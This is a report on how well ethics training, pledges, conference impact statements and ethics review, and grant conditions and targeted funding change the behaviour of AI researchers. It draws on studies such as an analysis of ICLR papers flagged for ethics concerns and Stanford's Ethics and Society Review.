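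Some of the review's results concern behaviour. Practical exercises and software that detects copied text generally reduced students' plagiarism. The design of journals' contribution forms affected how truthfully authors reported who did what. Such a form can work without making authors more ethical, and an AI conference could redesign one far more easily than it could train ten thousand authors.

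*Impact and Assessment of Research Integrity Teaching* (Crean, Gordijn and Kearns, 2024) reviewed 86 publications and found disagreement about whether such teaching improves behaviour. Thirteen claimed that it does and eight that it cannot, and all of them offered evidence. Part of the problem is measurement, since 31 publications mentioned unvalidated surveys as a way to assess courses and only three mentioned direct observation. The review also cites a survey in which 93% of respondents believed they were honest and trustworthy, while 73% admitted they had recently lied or cheated.

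Surveys of working researchers are not encouraging either. *Magnitude and Factors Associated with Research Misconduct at a Public University*, a survey in Ethiopia, found no significant link between earlier ethics training and misconduct. Hofmann, Thoresen and Holm (2023) surveyed people who had received a medical doctorate in Oslo in 2019, compared them with first-year doctoral candidates, and concluded that *Research Integrity Attitudes and Behaviors are Difficult to alter*. Only 94 of the 186 graduates replied.

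*Investigating the links between questionable research practices, scientific norms and organisational culture* found that researchers whose institutions offered integrity training reported no fewer questionable practices than others. Researchers reported fewer when they described their workplace as supportive, meaning that it had expertise in handling breaches, ways of detecting and punishing them, and protection for whistleblowers. The survey measured whether training was available, not whether anyone attended, and honest researchers may think better of their employers. Still, the results suggest that engineers may learn more from seeing colleagues' reports taken seriously than from a course.

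The closest study to a randomised trial of personal commitment is *Testing an active intervention to deter researchers’ use of questionable research practices* (2019). Bruton, Brown and colleagues asked 201 working scientists to write for three to five minutes. A random half wrote about how they model integrity in their own work and how this fits their core ethical standards. The control group wrote about why fabrication, falsification and plagiarism are wrong. Everyone then rated 15 ethically ambiguous practices on a scale from 1 to 7.

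The scientists who had written about their own integrity were, if anything, slightly more willing to engage in the practices (2.83 against 2.63) and slightly more inclined to rationalise them (2.71 against 2.34), but neither difference was statistically significant. Bruton and colleagues suspect that writing about one's own integrity may encourage people to make excuses. The control group had also been thinking about ethics, so the exercise might still be better than no exercise. The exercise was also private, whereas people who sign a public pledge risk their reputation if they break it.

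Part of the case for pledges was a finding that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. The journal that published the best-known study of that effect retracted it in 2021, after other researchers found signs of fabricated data.

### Ethics in computing courses

Several universities, including Harvard and Toronto, now include short ethics modules in ordinary computer science courses. Evaluations of such modules have mostly measured students' self-reported interest and confidence. One comparison, not specific to computing, found that embedded modules and stand-alone ethics courses both raised participants' moral courage and their belief that they could act ethically. Neither changed participants' moral judgement or knowledge of responsible research practices.

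Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Design*, studied five teams of Finnish undergraduates designing a futuristic product. Their course required them to use a nine-step procedure for ethical decisions, borrowed from business ethics. The teams disliked the procedure and cared more about whether their product was useful, but they followed the steps, which left a written record of their decisions and reasons. They did not accept accountability for the design, and some assigned it to the product's eventual users.

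Vakkuri and colleagues concluded that this sort of commitment brings immediate results but disappears when the outside pressure does. A study of five teams with no comparison class can't establish much, but the pattern is believable. It suggests that an employer who wants ethical records should require them in every project and not rely on a habit from university.

A better evaluation would include an ethical problem in the coursework. A random half of the class could take the ethics module. A month later, the instructor could hand out a dataset containing people's medical details, without comment, and count how many students in each half raise the problem. This would measure the module's effect on behaviour and cost almost nothing.

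### Biosecurity codes and dual-use education

Biology is the closest precedent for AI, because life scientists have worried for decades about dual use, where the same research can be used for good or harm. The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors, so a good deal depends on scientists themselves. From the mid-2000s, Brian Rappert and Malcolm Dando ran seminars for life scientists in more than a dozen countries. They found that few participants had considered how others might misuse their work and that many knew little about the convention. Teaching scientists about these risks was therefore a sensible response.

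The Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines (2021) are the best-known attempt to turn such awareness into professional norms. Tianjin University, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the InterAcademy Partnership, a network of national science academies, developed them together. The guidelines set out ten principles, including managing risks during research, training staff and taking care over what to publish. They are voluntary, and governments and institutions are supposed to write or amend their own codes to fit them.

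Supporters can count the academies that endorse the guidelines and the institutions that adopt a code, but nobody seems to have measured whether laboratories with a code turn down dangerous experiments or report accidents more often than laboratories without one. Evaluations of dual-use teaching tend to be before-and-after surveys of awareness, with the usual weaknesses of that method.

A biosecurity code may also have more existing oversight to build on than an AI code would. Many biologists who handle dangerous organisms need permits and answer to a safety officer, so a code can tell them whom to consult, whereas an AI researcher can often publish a model without asking anyone.

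### Pledges and open letters

Biologists have twice promised to stop particular experiments and, as far as anyone knows, kept the promise. In 1974 a group led by Paul Berg asked colleagues to put off certain kinds of genetic engineering until scientists had discussed the risks, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments that could make H5N1 bird flu spread more easily between mammals. The pause lasted about a year.

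Both promises named a specific experiment, and the 2012 signatories included the heads of the laboratories doing the work. Cheating was risky in such a small field, because anyone who broke the pause would have had to hide the results. But governments were also considering restrictions in 2012, so some signatories may have promised only what they expected to be forced to do anyway.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published one of the best-known open letters on AI. It called on all AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed, but no leading laboratory paused. Most of the signatories were not training such systems, so a pause would not have required them to change their own work. Elon Musk, who signed, announced a new AI company, xAI,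 in July 2023.

Two months after the letter, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it. It committed them to no action, so nobody could break it. It was good evidence of what they were prepared to say in public, and it may have influenced people who read it, but that is a separate effect from changing the signatories. (Statements signed by parliamentarians have the same limitation.)

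A 2018 pledge on lethal autonomous weapons came closer to naming a target behaviour, since its signatories, including Google DeepMind, promised not to take part in developing, making, trading or using such weapons. It had no system for checking whether they complied. Google separately promised that year not to design AI for weapons, after thousands of its employees had signed a letter against a Pentagon contract called Project Maven. The company let the contract lapse, so the letter seems to have changed the employer's behaviour rather than that of the employees who signed it. Google needed these employees, and some resigned. It dropped the promise about weapons in February 2025.

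Comparing researchers who sign a pledge with those who don't is a poor way to tell whether signing changes behaviour, because the most careful researchers are the most likely to sign. Organisers could instead invite a random half of a list to sign, then compare the two halves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of those invited sign a pledge to seek outside review before publishing risky work. Later, 20% of the signatories and 5% of those who declined have sought a review, so the pledge appears to have added 15 percentage points. But the rate across the whole invited group is 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 5% = 11%. If 10% of those not invited also sought a review, the invitation added one point. Assuming the invitation affected only those who signed, the pledge raised their rate by 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5 points, a sixth of the apparent effect.

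## Impact statements and ethics review at AI conferences

Researchers have stronger reasons to comply with the people who decide whether to publish their work than with a code of ethics, which they can ignore with few consequences. Most of the leading places to publish AI research are annual conferences, the largest of which include NeurIPS (Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning) and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations). Having a paper accepted helps doctoral students get jobs and professors win grants, so the organisers can demand something in return.

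AI conferences have mostly used their influence over researchers in two ways. They ask for impact statements, which describe the possible effects of a paper's research on society, and they let peer reviewers flag papers for ethics review. Writing the statement is supposed to make researchers think about harm. If their paper is flagged, they also risk a lower score from a reviewer who dislikes their response to the ethical concerns.

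Ethics review at conferences has limited power. A company can announce a model on its own website without submitting a paper to a conference, and anyone can post a preprint, a version of a paper that no reviewer has approved. Reviewers also usually see the work only after the researchers have collected the data and run the experiments.

### The NeurIPS statement of 2020

In 2018 Brent Hecht and other computer scientists proposed that peer reviewers should make researchers discuss the negative effects of their work. NeurIPS adopted much of the idea in 2020, when it required every paper to include a statement covering positive and negative outcomes. The statement did not count towards the page limit. If the work was very theoretical, the authors could write that the requirement did not apply. Technical reviewers could also flag a paper for a team of ethics experts to examine.

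The organisers sent mixed messages about whether an impact statement could lead to rejection. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) notes that they ruled out rejecting a paper solely because of its statement on one official page, but warned on another that reviewers might reject papers on ethical grounds. About 9% of submissions had no statement, although accepted papers had to include one in the final version.

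A year later, new organisers replaced the separate statement with a checklist. According to *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021), they explained that authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist covered good research practice in general and included a question about whether authors had discussed any potential negative effects on society. Any such discussion now counted towards the page limit. The organisers allowed an extra page to make up for this, but authors could use it for more results instead.

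### What researchers wrote

Ashurst and colleagues analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2020. The average length was 169 words. Researchers effectively opted out in 10% of papers overall, 25% of theory papers, and 1% of papers on the social aspects of machine learning. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in the paper on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on analysing the model's possible harms. Synonyms of "positive" were more common than synonyms of "negative" (4.6 against 3.6 per statement), but this is a crude measure, since a researcher can describe a medical benefit without using any such word.

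Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements, chosen at random. Efficiency came up in 30% of them, bias or fairness in 24%, privacy in 19% and effects on jobs in 6%. Some researchers treated efficiency as good in itself and didn't explain whom it would help. Sixty-four percent of the statements mentioned who might be affected, though often only by naming a field such as healthcare. Only 10% mentioned when the effects might occur, seldom more precisely than "immediate" or "long-term". Many statements described benefits at length and then ended with a brief caveat. One team conceded that its method, like any other of its kind, might have military uses.

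*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) surveyed 50 people online, 37 of whom had submitted a paper. The vast majority of those who submitted had spent less than two hours on the impact statement. "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels," one respondent wrote. Others valued being made to think about the effects of their research. People chose whether to answer the survey, so the exact percentages mean little. Even so, more than three-quarters of those who had submitted believed that nobody took the statements into consideration. If most authors believed that, the organisers were hardly using their power over publication. They required a statement but did not reward a good one, so 2020 was a weak test of what a conference could achieve.

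*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) compared a conference that offers an optional extra page for ethics with one that requires an ethics statement. At the first, researchers used the page in 37 of 133 papers (28%), and only 29 of these discussed possible harms. At the second, 49 of 50 AI papers had a statement, but most were a single paragraph that followed the wording of the guidelines, which asked mainly about funding, conflicts of interest and consent. Requiring a statement seems to be enough to get one written, but its content depends heavily on what the organisers ask.

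### Current rules

The table below gives the rules for 2026 and, for ICLR, for the 2027 conference. It draws on the NeurIPS 2026 handbook, ICML's *Research Ethics* policy and ICLR's author guidelines. Computer security conferences, which publish a growing amount of AI work, have stricter rules. The information on these conferences comes from interviews and documents collected for *Reflection, Education, Consistency* (Hantke, Mrowczynski and colleagues) and from a comparison in *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2026).

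| Conference | What authors must write | How organisers handle a concern |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | A checklist that includes societal impact (a separate section is optional) | Ethics reviewers comment on flagged papers, and the programme chairs can reject one in extreme cases |
| ICML | A discussion of any risks directly associated with the work | Reviewers flag papers under six headings, including privacy, discrimination and harmful applications |
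| ICLR | An acknowledgement of the code of ethics (a statement of up to one page is optional) | Reviewers raise possible violations, and the organisers can reject the paper |
| USENIX Security | An ethics section that weighs harms against benefits and lists safeguards or remaining risks | An ethics committee advises, and the programme chairs decide |
| IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy | An ethics section | An ethics committee advises, and the programme chairs decide |
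| ACM CCS | An ethics discussion where the work calls for one | The chairs of each subject track handle it |

Ethics review at AI conferences is mostly advisory. NeurIPS asks its ethics reviewers whether the flagged concern is valid, whether the first reviewers missed any others, and whether the authors' safeguards are sufficient, but authors don't have to remove the risk completely. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes the process as neither disciplinary nor punitive. Rejections on ethical grounds are rare, and in past cases the organisers gave the authors guidance and invited them to revise and resubmit. The handbook tells reviewers to reward authors for being open about possible harms. This is sensible, because authors who expected to be marked down for disclosing harms would not mention them.

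Full ethics reviews are also fairly uncommon. About 4% of submissions to language processing conferences have received one, according to ACL's *ethical review recommendations*. Mistaken flags are common enough there that the organisers keep a list of them with suggested replies. These conferences began publishing authors' checklists in 2025, when ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* announced that each accepted paper would include its completed checklist as an appendix, so readers as well as reviewers can now catch careless answers.

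ICML does not require researchers to deal comprehensively with speculative risks, especially those from unforeseeable uses of general-purpose methods. This is reasonable when reviewers have many papers to read in two weeks, but it leaves out much of what worries people about advanced AI, such as a training method that helps someone else build a system nobody can control. In practice, reviewers are much better placed to ask about consent, privacy or the release of a dangerous tool.

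### Stricter rules at security conferences

Security conferences tightened their ethics rules after a scandal in which a University of Minnesota team deliberately submitted flawed code to Linux, a widely used operating system, without asking its maintainers. A leading conference accepted the resulting paper in 2021, and two of the top four security conferences set up ethics committees the following year. In 2025 USENIX Security became the first of the four to require an ethics section in every paper. It rejected over 20% of submissions in the first round, mainly because authors had left the section out.

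Losing a paper this way probably teaches authors to include the section next time, but they may still put little thought into it. Hantke and colleagues interviewed 20 security researchers, half of them senior. Two junior researchers mentioned copying text from other papers or having a language model write the section. One senior researcher feared that strict enforcement would encourage minimal effort, much as strict password rules led people to reuse weak passwords. But another participant recalled thinking more about ethics for USENIX than for any other conference, and now starts new papers from that reflection. The interviews can't show which reaction is more common.

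Happe and Cito audited 54 papers presenting AI agents that break into computer systems on their own, to see whether security researchers act on the dangers they describe. Of the papers, 57% mentioned possible misuse, but only 15% reported a concrete safeguard against it. Far more (91%) described precautions in their own experiments, such as running the agent in an isolated environment. Half released the code or the prompts that drive the agent.

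Most of these papers predate the 2026 rules, so the audit provides a baseline but can't show whether the rules work. Happe and Cito suspect the gap may persist, because authors can satisfy most of the requirements by documenting harms without preventing any. USENIX does ask authors to list the risks they have left unaddressed. Repeating the audit on papers submitted under the new rules would show whether this requirement makes a difference.

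### What happened to flagged papers after rejection

The best evidence on whether ethics flags change research comes from *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues, 2026). It compares flagged ICLR submissions that were rejected or withdrawn with their next public versions. The study uses ICLR because ICLR publishes every submission and review, whereas NeurIPS and ICML release a rejected paper only if its authors agree.

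Nishi and colleagues collected 47,893 ICLR submissions and 185,194 reviews from 2021 to 2026 and looked for reviews in which the reviewer had ticked a box to flag an ethics concern. They found 2,498 flagged submissions, and the yearly number rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged submissions, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn.

Finding the later versions took more work, because authors often change a paper's title, summary or list of co-authors. The team searched OpenAlex, an open index of academic publications, for variants of each title, the authors' surnames and distinctive terms from the summary. This produced 6,618 candidates, which the team ranked by how closely their titles, authors and summaries matched the earlier versions. The team then read the 601 closest pairs and confirmed that in 446 of them both versions came from the same project.

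Four researchers then coded the pairs by hand. For each pair, they found the concern in the original review, compared the relevant parts of the two versions, and chose one of five categories.

| What the authors changed | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing observable that related to the concern | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as the claims or the discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
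| Mainly procedures, such as consent, access or release | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data, models or evaluations | 5 | 1% |

Authors therefore changed how they did the research in 76 cases, or 17%. For example, some removed details that identified people, and others obtained approval from an ethics board or added safety tests.

Even this 17% may overstate the effect of the flags, because researchers also improve their methods between submissions for other reasons. The study has no comparison group of rejected papers without flags. If 10% of similar unflagged papers added consent procedures or safety tests, the flags would account for only 7 percentage points. The coding also required judgement, and Nishi and colleagues do not report how often the coders agreed.

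Other features of the study could make flags look less effective than they are. Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would miss any project abandoned because of a flag. They found no later version for 1,411 of the 1,857 papers. Many of these, particularly those from 2026, were probably still unpublished or hard to match. But if flags had led authors to abandon just 5% of the 1,411, that would be about 70 projects, almost as many as the 76 in which authors changed their research.

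The study also leaves out the 641 flagged papers that ICLR presumably accepted. Some of their authors may have changed their work to get it accepted, which is how conference review is supposed to work. Some flags are also mistaken, and authors who received those were right to change nothing. If half of the 446 flags were mistaken and all the changes followed valid ones, authors would have responded to 76 of 223 valid flags, or 34%.

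A randomised trial could largely settle whether ethics review changes papers. NeurIPS already runs randomised experiments on its review process. Its organisers could send a random half of the papers with milder ethics flags to ethics reviewers, leave the rest to the ordinary reviewers, and compare the next public versions of both groups.

### Why authors dropped their concessions

To learn why authors changed so little, Nishi and colleagues read the complete review histories of 25 papers. They found that authors often answered ethical criticism at length while reviewers could still raise their scores, and sometimes conceded part of the point. Many of these concessions were missing from the next version. Once ICLR had rejected a paper, the reviewers who had raised the concern had no further say. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had mentioned the concern, so a new panel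 might well miss it.

A rough calculation shows how the incentive weakens. Making a change helps an author's chances of publication only if

q × L × V > c

where q is the probability that a reviewer will raise the concern, L is how much an unresolved concern lowers the chance of acceptance, V is the value of acceptance to the author, and c is the cost of making the change. Suppose that acceptance is worth 12 weeks of work and an unresolved concern lowers the chance of it by 20 percentage points. While the original reviewer is still involved, q is 1, and it is worth spending up to 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 weeks on the problem. At the next conference, suppose each of four new reviewers has a one-in-ten chance of raising it. Then q falls to 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, and the change is worth only about 0.8 weeks. Rewriting a paragraph takes an afternoon, so authors may still do that. Collecting a dataset again with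 proper consent could take months, which was too expensive even before the rejection.

The numbers are invented, and the formula ignores authors who care about the harm itself. Page limits could also explain the missing concessions. ICLR allows an extra page during the discussion period and exempts the ethics statement from the page limit, while NeurIPS counts any discussion of societal impact towards its limit. An author who moves a paper from ICLR to NeurIPS may cut the concession to save space.

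Nishi and colleagues also invited 25 authors to an interview, but only three accepted, too few to show how common their views are. One described reviews as "mostly to filter out papers" and had mostly added tables and metrics. Another accepted several of the criticisms as fair but thought the main one was about presentation. That team cut the disputed part of the paper, rewrote the introduction and recruited 5,000 people for another round of data labelling. The third compared review to a coin flip, and had rewritten the introduction and summary but left the methods and results essentially unchanged.

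### Whether the proposed remedies would work

Nishi and colleagues' main proposal is that authors who resubmit a paper should have to confidentially disclose any earlier ethics flag. These authors would give the flag's category and say whether they had changed the research or disputed the concern. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the matter without passing on the earlier reviews or scores to the other reviewers.

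This brings q in the formula back close to 1, which directly addresses the loss of leverage after rejection. In the invented example, it would again make a two-week safety test worthwhile, but it still would not justify months of new data collection. Organisers could check what authors said about flags from ICLR, because its reviews are public, but they could not easily check flags from most other conferences. They would also need to keep the information from ordinary reviewers, because NeurIPS tells reviewers not to look for a paper's earlier reviews in case they learn who wrote the paper.

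Disclosure might make reviewers reluctant to flag a junior researcher's paper, since later conferences would learn of the flag, and might lead authors to turn to journals that do not ask about earlier flags. It would also pass on mistaken flags, which makes the independent assessment essential.

Security researchers have discussed a similar remedy, a single ethics board for their top four conferences. One person Hantke and colleagues interviewed had seen one of these conferences reject a paper on ethical grounds and another accept it. A shared board would make that less likely, at least if it kept records. Participants rated the idea 4 out of 5 on average after being told to ignore feasibility, but several doubted that anyone could staff the board.

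A second proposal is to review the ethics of a project before researchers write the full paper. Changes are easier to make at that stage, since a consent form is easy to revise before anyone has signed it. This is the only proposal that deals with changes too hard to make at the end. However, conference organisers first hear of most projects when they are nearly finished. A short ethics submission due a few weeks before the paper deadline would hardly help, and one due a year ahead would exclude anyone whose plans had changed.

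Two of the senior security researchers remembered a voluntary service that answered authors' ethical questions in advance, but it closed because few people used it. They said this was partly because the researchers who most need advice may not realise that their work raises an ethical question. Three junior participants wanted to be able to consult ethics committees early, but at least four senior ones thought the committees lacked the capacity. Funders are better placed to review projects' ethics early because they see projects before they start. Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, for example, makes the release of grant money depend on an ethics review.

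Nishi and colleagues also recommend matching reviewers more closely to the subject of the paper. One of their interviewees was frustrated with reviewers who repeated objections to text the authors had already revised, and another felt that computer scientists had missed the larger picture. Expert reviewers would probably raise fewer mistaken concerns, and authors might find them easier to believe. But better matching would barely change q or c. It would help with authors who reject a criticism because they think the reviewer misunderstood, but do little about authors who accept the criticism and still find it easier to leave the research unchanged. The evidence is also thin, resting largely on the complaints of two authors whose papers ICLR had not accepted.

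### The value of statements when projects do not change

Some people argue that impact statements are worthwhile even if researchers do not change their research. Nanayakkara and colleagues discuss one such argument, that moral reflection has value in itself. Another is that the statements inform other people. A reader who learns that a medical model was trained mostly on data from Europeans may decide not to use it elsewhere, even if the researchers never retrain it. By this standard, the changes improved many of the 153 papers in which authors mainly revised the wording. Nishi and colleagues accept that narrower claims and clearer limitations can be valuable, but do not count them as changes to the research.

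Statements also show which dangers researchers recognise and which they overlook. Ashurst and colleagues found that privacy, fairness, robustness and safety were common themes in 2020, which could help organisers decide what to include in their guidance. Barnett and colleagues found that only three of 29 music papers discussing harms mentioned effects on the climate.

The argument that writing impact statements makes researchers reflect is weaker than it was in 2020, when even a careless author had to spend half an hour composing a paragraph. Today a language model can produce a fluent statement in seconds, and the author may barely read it. Statements can still inform readers, because an accurate warning is useful whoever drafted it. But readers learn nothing new from a generic paragraph, and it may falsely reassure them that someone has considered the risks.

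Reflection might also influence the researchers' next project, when they can still choose the question and the data. Nishi and colleagues followed the same project from one version to the next, so they could not have detected this. Someone could look for it in ICLR's public records by comparing the later projects of researchers whose papers were flagged with those of researchers who submitted similar papers that were not flagged.

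## Using research funding to change what researchers do

Unlike conference organisers, funders see a project before it starts, and they hold money that the researchers need to carry it out.

Research funders can use their money to influence researchers in two ways. They can attach a condition to a grant, so that researchers receive it only after they have dealt with the risks of their project. They can also offer money for different work, for example by announcing grants for AI safety, in the hope of attracting people who would otherwise have studied something else.

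### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

American universities already have institutional review boards, committees that protect the people who take part in research. Under federal rules, these boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying a study's findings. Many AI projects also have no human participants, so the boards often decline to review them.

In 2020 a group at Stanford University set up the Ethics and Society Review to fill this gap. *ESR* (Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants for AI research, agreed not to release money until the researchers had completed the review.

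Applicants submit a statement, often about a page long, with their proposal. The first part describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world. The second part sets out principles that anyone in the field should follow to reduce those risks, and the design decisions that put those principles into practice. The organisers added the second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

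HAI then judges the scientific merit of the proposals and passes only those it wants to fund to a faculty panel. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from roughly the same field as the applicants and another from a different field, such as philosophy or history. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals with the highest ratings.

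All the researchers receive the comments, and those whose projects cause little concern have nothing more to do. The others must reply, and the panel's chairs handle the correspondence so that panel members don't have to argue openly with colleagues. According to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, the exchange takes one to two weeks, and the researchers' written replies can include commitments to specific safeguards. The panel then sends its recommendation to HAI, which makes the decision and releases the money.

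The formula for conference authors, q × L × V > c, suggests that this should work better than an ethics flag. The panel reads every proposal that HAI wants to fund, so q, the chance that someone raises a concern, is high. The effort of making a change, c, is low because the work has hardly begun. The weak point is L, the damage an unresolved concern does to the researchers' chances of funding. If the panel almost never turns a project down, a poor answer may lead only to another round of email.

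One team wanted to use a sensor to measure people's stress at work. In its statement, the team acknowledged that oppressive employers could use the sensor for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. The team's reply covered data protection but not what would happen once the sensor was sold. The researchers eventually promised that every paper from the project would explain the privacy features and why they matter, and the panel accepted. Anyone can check whether they kept this promise, but it does little to restrain an employer who buys the sensor.

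A larger project on AI tutors got further. The panel pointed out that a system designed to keep students engaged might focus on those most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out. The researchers committed to consulting experts in educational equity throughout the project, testing the system on diverse groups, and designing it for use with a teacher in the room.

### What the first year showed

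The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year, six for large grants and 35 for smaller seed grants. All six large projects and ten of the seed projects (29%) needed at least one more round of review. The panel eventually supported all 41. It pointed out new risks in 26 of the 35 seed projects, so it did more than check that applicants had filled in the form.

Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers of the seed projects and got answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who responded, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. *Ethics and society review*, the version published in a journal, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%, which is consistent with 15 of 26 people. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects whose researchers didn't answer, the share would fall to about 38%.

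All respondents were willing to go through the review again, but 37% of those who had passed without a further round would do so only if it was compulsory. The respondents who had gone through further rounds would all do it voluntarily.

The interviews clarify what "influenced" meant. Four of the 16 researchers could name a concrete change they had made, and one of these was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later. Five saw no effect on their design, and one said the panel's concerns were about data the team had already collected. Only five of the 15 projects in the interviews had needed a further round, so many of these researchers may have had little to fix.

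All of this was self-reported by people who had just received money through the process they were rating. Nobody had measured their habits beforehand, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of the review. Stanford's files may contain better evidence. The researchers made written commitments, which someone could compare with the papers their projects later produced.

### Later results and adoption elsewhere

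By November 2024, the review had covered more than 160 proposals and $67 million in research funds, according to a letter from Stanford HAI (2024) to the National Science Foundation, the main US funder of computer science. The most common risks were bias (in 80% of projects), deliberate misuse (61%) and worsening inequality (60%). Stanford HAI also claims that the review has had a lasting influence on how researchers think, but supports this with examples and counts of activity, so the first-year survey remains the main evidence on outcomes.

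In one example involving a severe risk, a team planned to build an algorithm to predict how toxic new chemicals are. While reading the sample risks in the application form, the researchers realised that someone could use it to design poisons. They promised to monitor how people used the tool, and the panel urged them to do more. The researchers then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. In COM-B terms, the form increased the team's psychological capability by making them aware of the risk while they could still act on it.

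Stanford University (2023) reported that several unnamed major technology companies were using the review as a model and that other Stanford programmes were exploring it. The Stanford Daily reported the same year that researchers had begun asking for reviews that no funder required.

Ethics conditions on grants are much older and more widespread than the Stanford scheme. Buljan, Pina and Marušić (2021), in *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020*, studied ethics reviews in the European Union's research programme, including those of 1,465 proposals to the European Research Council that had received conditional ethics clearance between 2016 and 2019. A large funder can evidently run such a system, though these numbers don't measure how much the conditions changed the research.

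### The price of a new topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, regularly issues calls for proposals that set aside $2–3 million for work on a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change the direction of a scientist's research.

Myers measured how closely each call matched each scientist's earlier publications, using an algorithm that compares the terms in two documents and gives rare terms more weight. The data covered about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a call, and the scientist applied in roughly one in 1,800 of them. Myers then estimated how the chance of applying depended on the closeness of the topic and the size of the fund, while allowing for the competition that scientists expected. The price of a change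 in direction is the ratio of the two effects:

extra money per unit of distance = (effect of closeness on applying) / (effect of money on applying)

A topic's closeness to a scientist's work affected the chance of applying far more than the size of the fund did. In one version of the estimates in Myers's appendix, a fund larger by one standard deviation raised the chance by 2 to 4 in 10,000, while a topic closer by one standard deviation raised it by about 17 in 10,000. The effect of closeness was also concentrated among the nearest scientists. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) notes that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

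The main result is that shifting a scientist's research topic by one standard deviation takes a fourfold increase in expected funding. The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the figure as an extra $1 million a year. One standard deviation is a fairly small change. For a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys, it is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine next and testing one against a monkey relative of HIV.

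Suppose the virologist has a one-in-four chance of winning $400,000 for the dengue trial. (The odds are invented, but the sum is close to the average first-year award in the data.) The expected funding is 0.25 × $400,000 = $100,000. To be equally attractive, a call for the less familiar vaccine would have to offer $400,000 in expected funding, which at the same odds means a grant of $1.6 million. The funder could instead offer $800,000 with a one-in-two chance of winning, since 0.5 × $800,000 = $400,000. A small funder might therefore attract newcomers more cheaply by rejecting fewer of them.

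Scientists who won the NIH's targeted grants published more than applicants who lost, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. Myers (2019), in *Scientist Led or Mission Oriented*, found this by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated budget limits. Myers also says that virtually no major funder directly pays scientists for the cost of switching fields, such as the time needed to learn a new one.

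*Specialisation and experience of research teams* (2026) cites other studies in which targeted funding temporarily changed what researchers worked on, and warns that such shifts could make their work less influential. It supports an older conclusion that the best way to promote a topic is to fund the people already working on it. That is good advice if those people need money, but it won't help if the field has too few researchers. Myers is more optimistic about targeted grants, because they seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost.

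AI researchers can probably change topic more easily than virologists. A single piece of laboratory equipment can cost more than $100,000, whereas someone who trains language models can study deception in them with much the same code and hardware. Doctoral students should find it easier still, as they have spent less time on a speciality. But many AI researchers could also earn far more at a company than any grant would pay. Myers's dollar figures therefore don't apply to AI, but the general pattern probably does, so a modest grant for AI safety will mostly attract people who were already close to the subject.

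### Grants, prizes and computing time for AI safety

Some funders have offered large sums for AI safety research. In 2025 Open Philanthropy, a foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, invited proposals for about $40 million in grants for technical safety research. The same year, the UK's AI Security Institute launched the £15 million Alignment Project, which offered grants of up to £1 million and access to computing power. The project tried to attract mathematicians, economists and others from outside the field.

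The number of applications to a funding call is weak evidence of whether it changed what anyone works on. Suppose a call pays for 100 projects at $300,000 each, but 90 of the teams would have done similar work anyway. The funder has spent $30 million and drawn in ten new teams, at $3 million each. It may also have helped the other 90 work faster or on a larger scale, but that is a separate benefit. To estimate the number of new teams, the funder could check what narrowly rejected applicants went on to publish.

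Counting safety papers before and after a funding call would be a misleading way to measure its effect, because AI researchers' interests also change for other reasons. *Societal AI Research Has Become Less Interdisciplinary* (Markus, Gilardi and Stetsenko, 2025) analysed over 100,000 AI papers for sentences about ethical values or social problems. Teams made up only of computer scientists wrote 49% of these sentences in 2014 and 71% in 2024. Markus and colleagues suggest explanations that include changing norms and a move towards applied research, but not grants.

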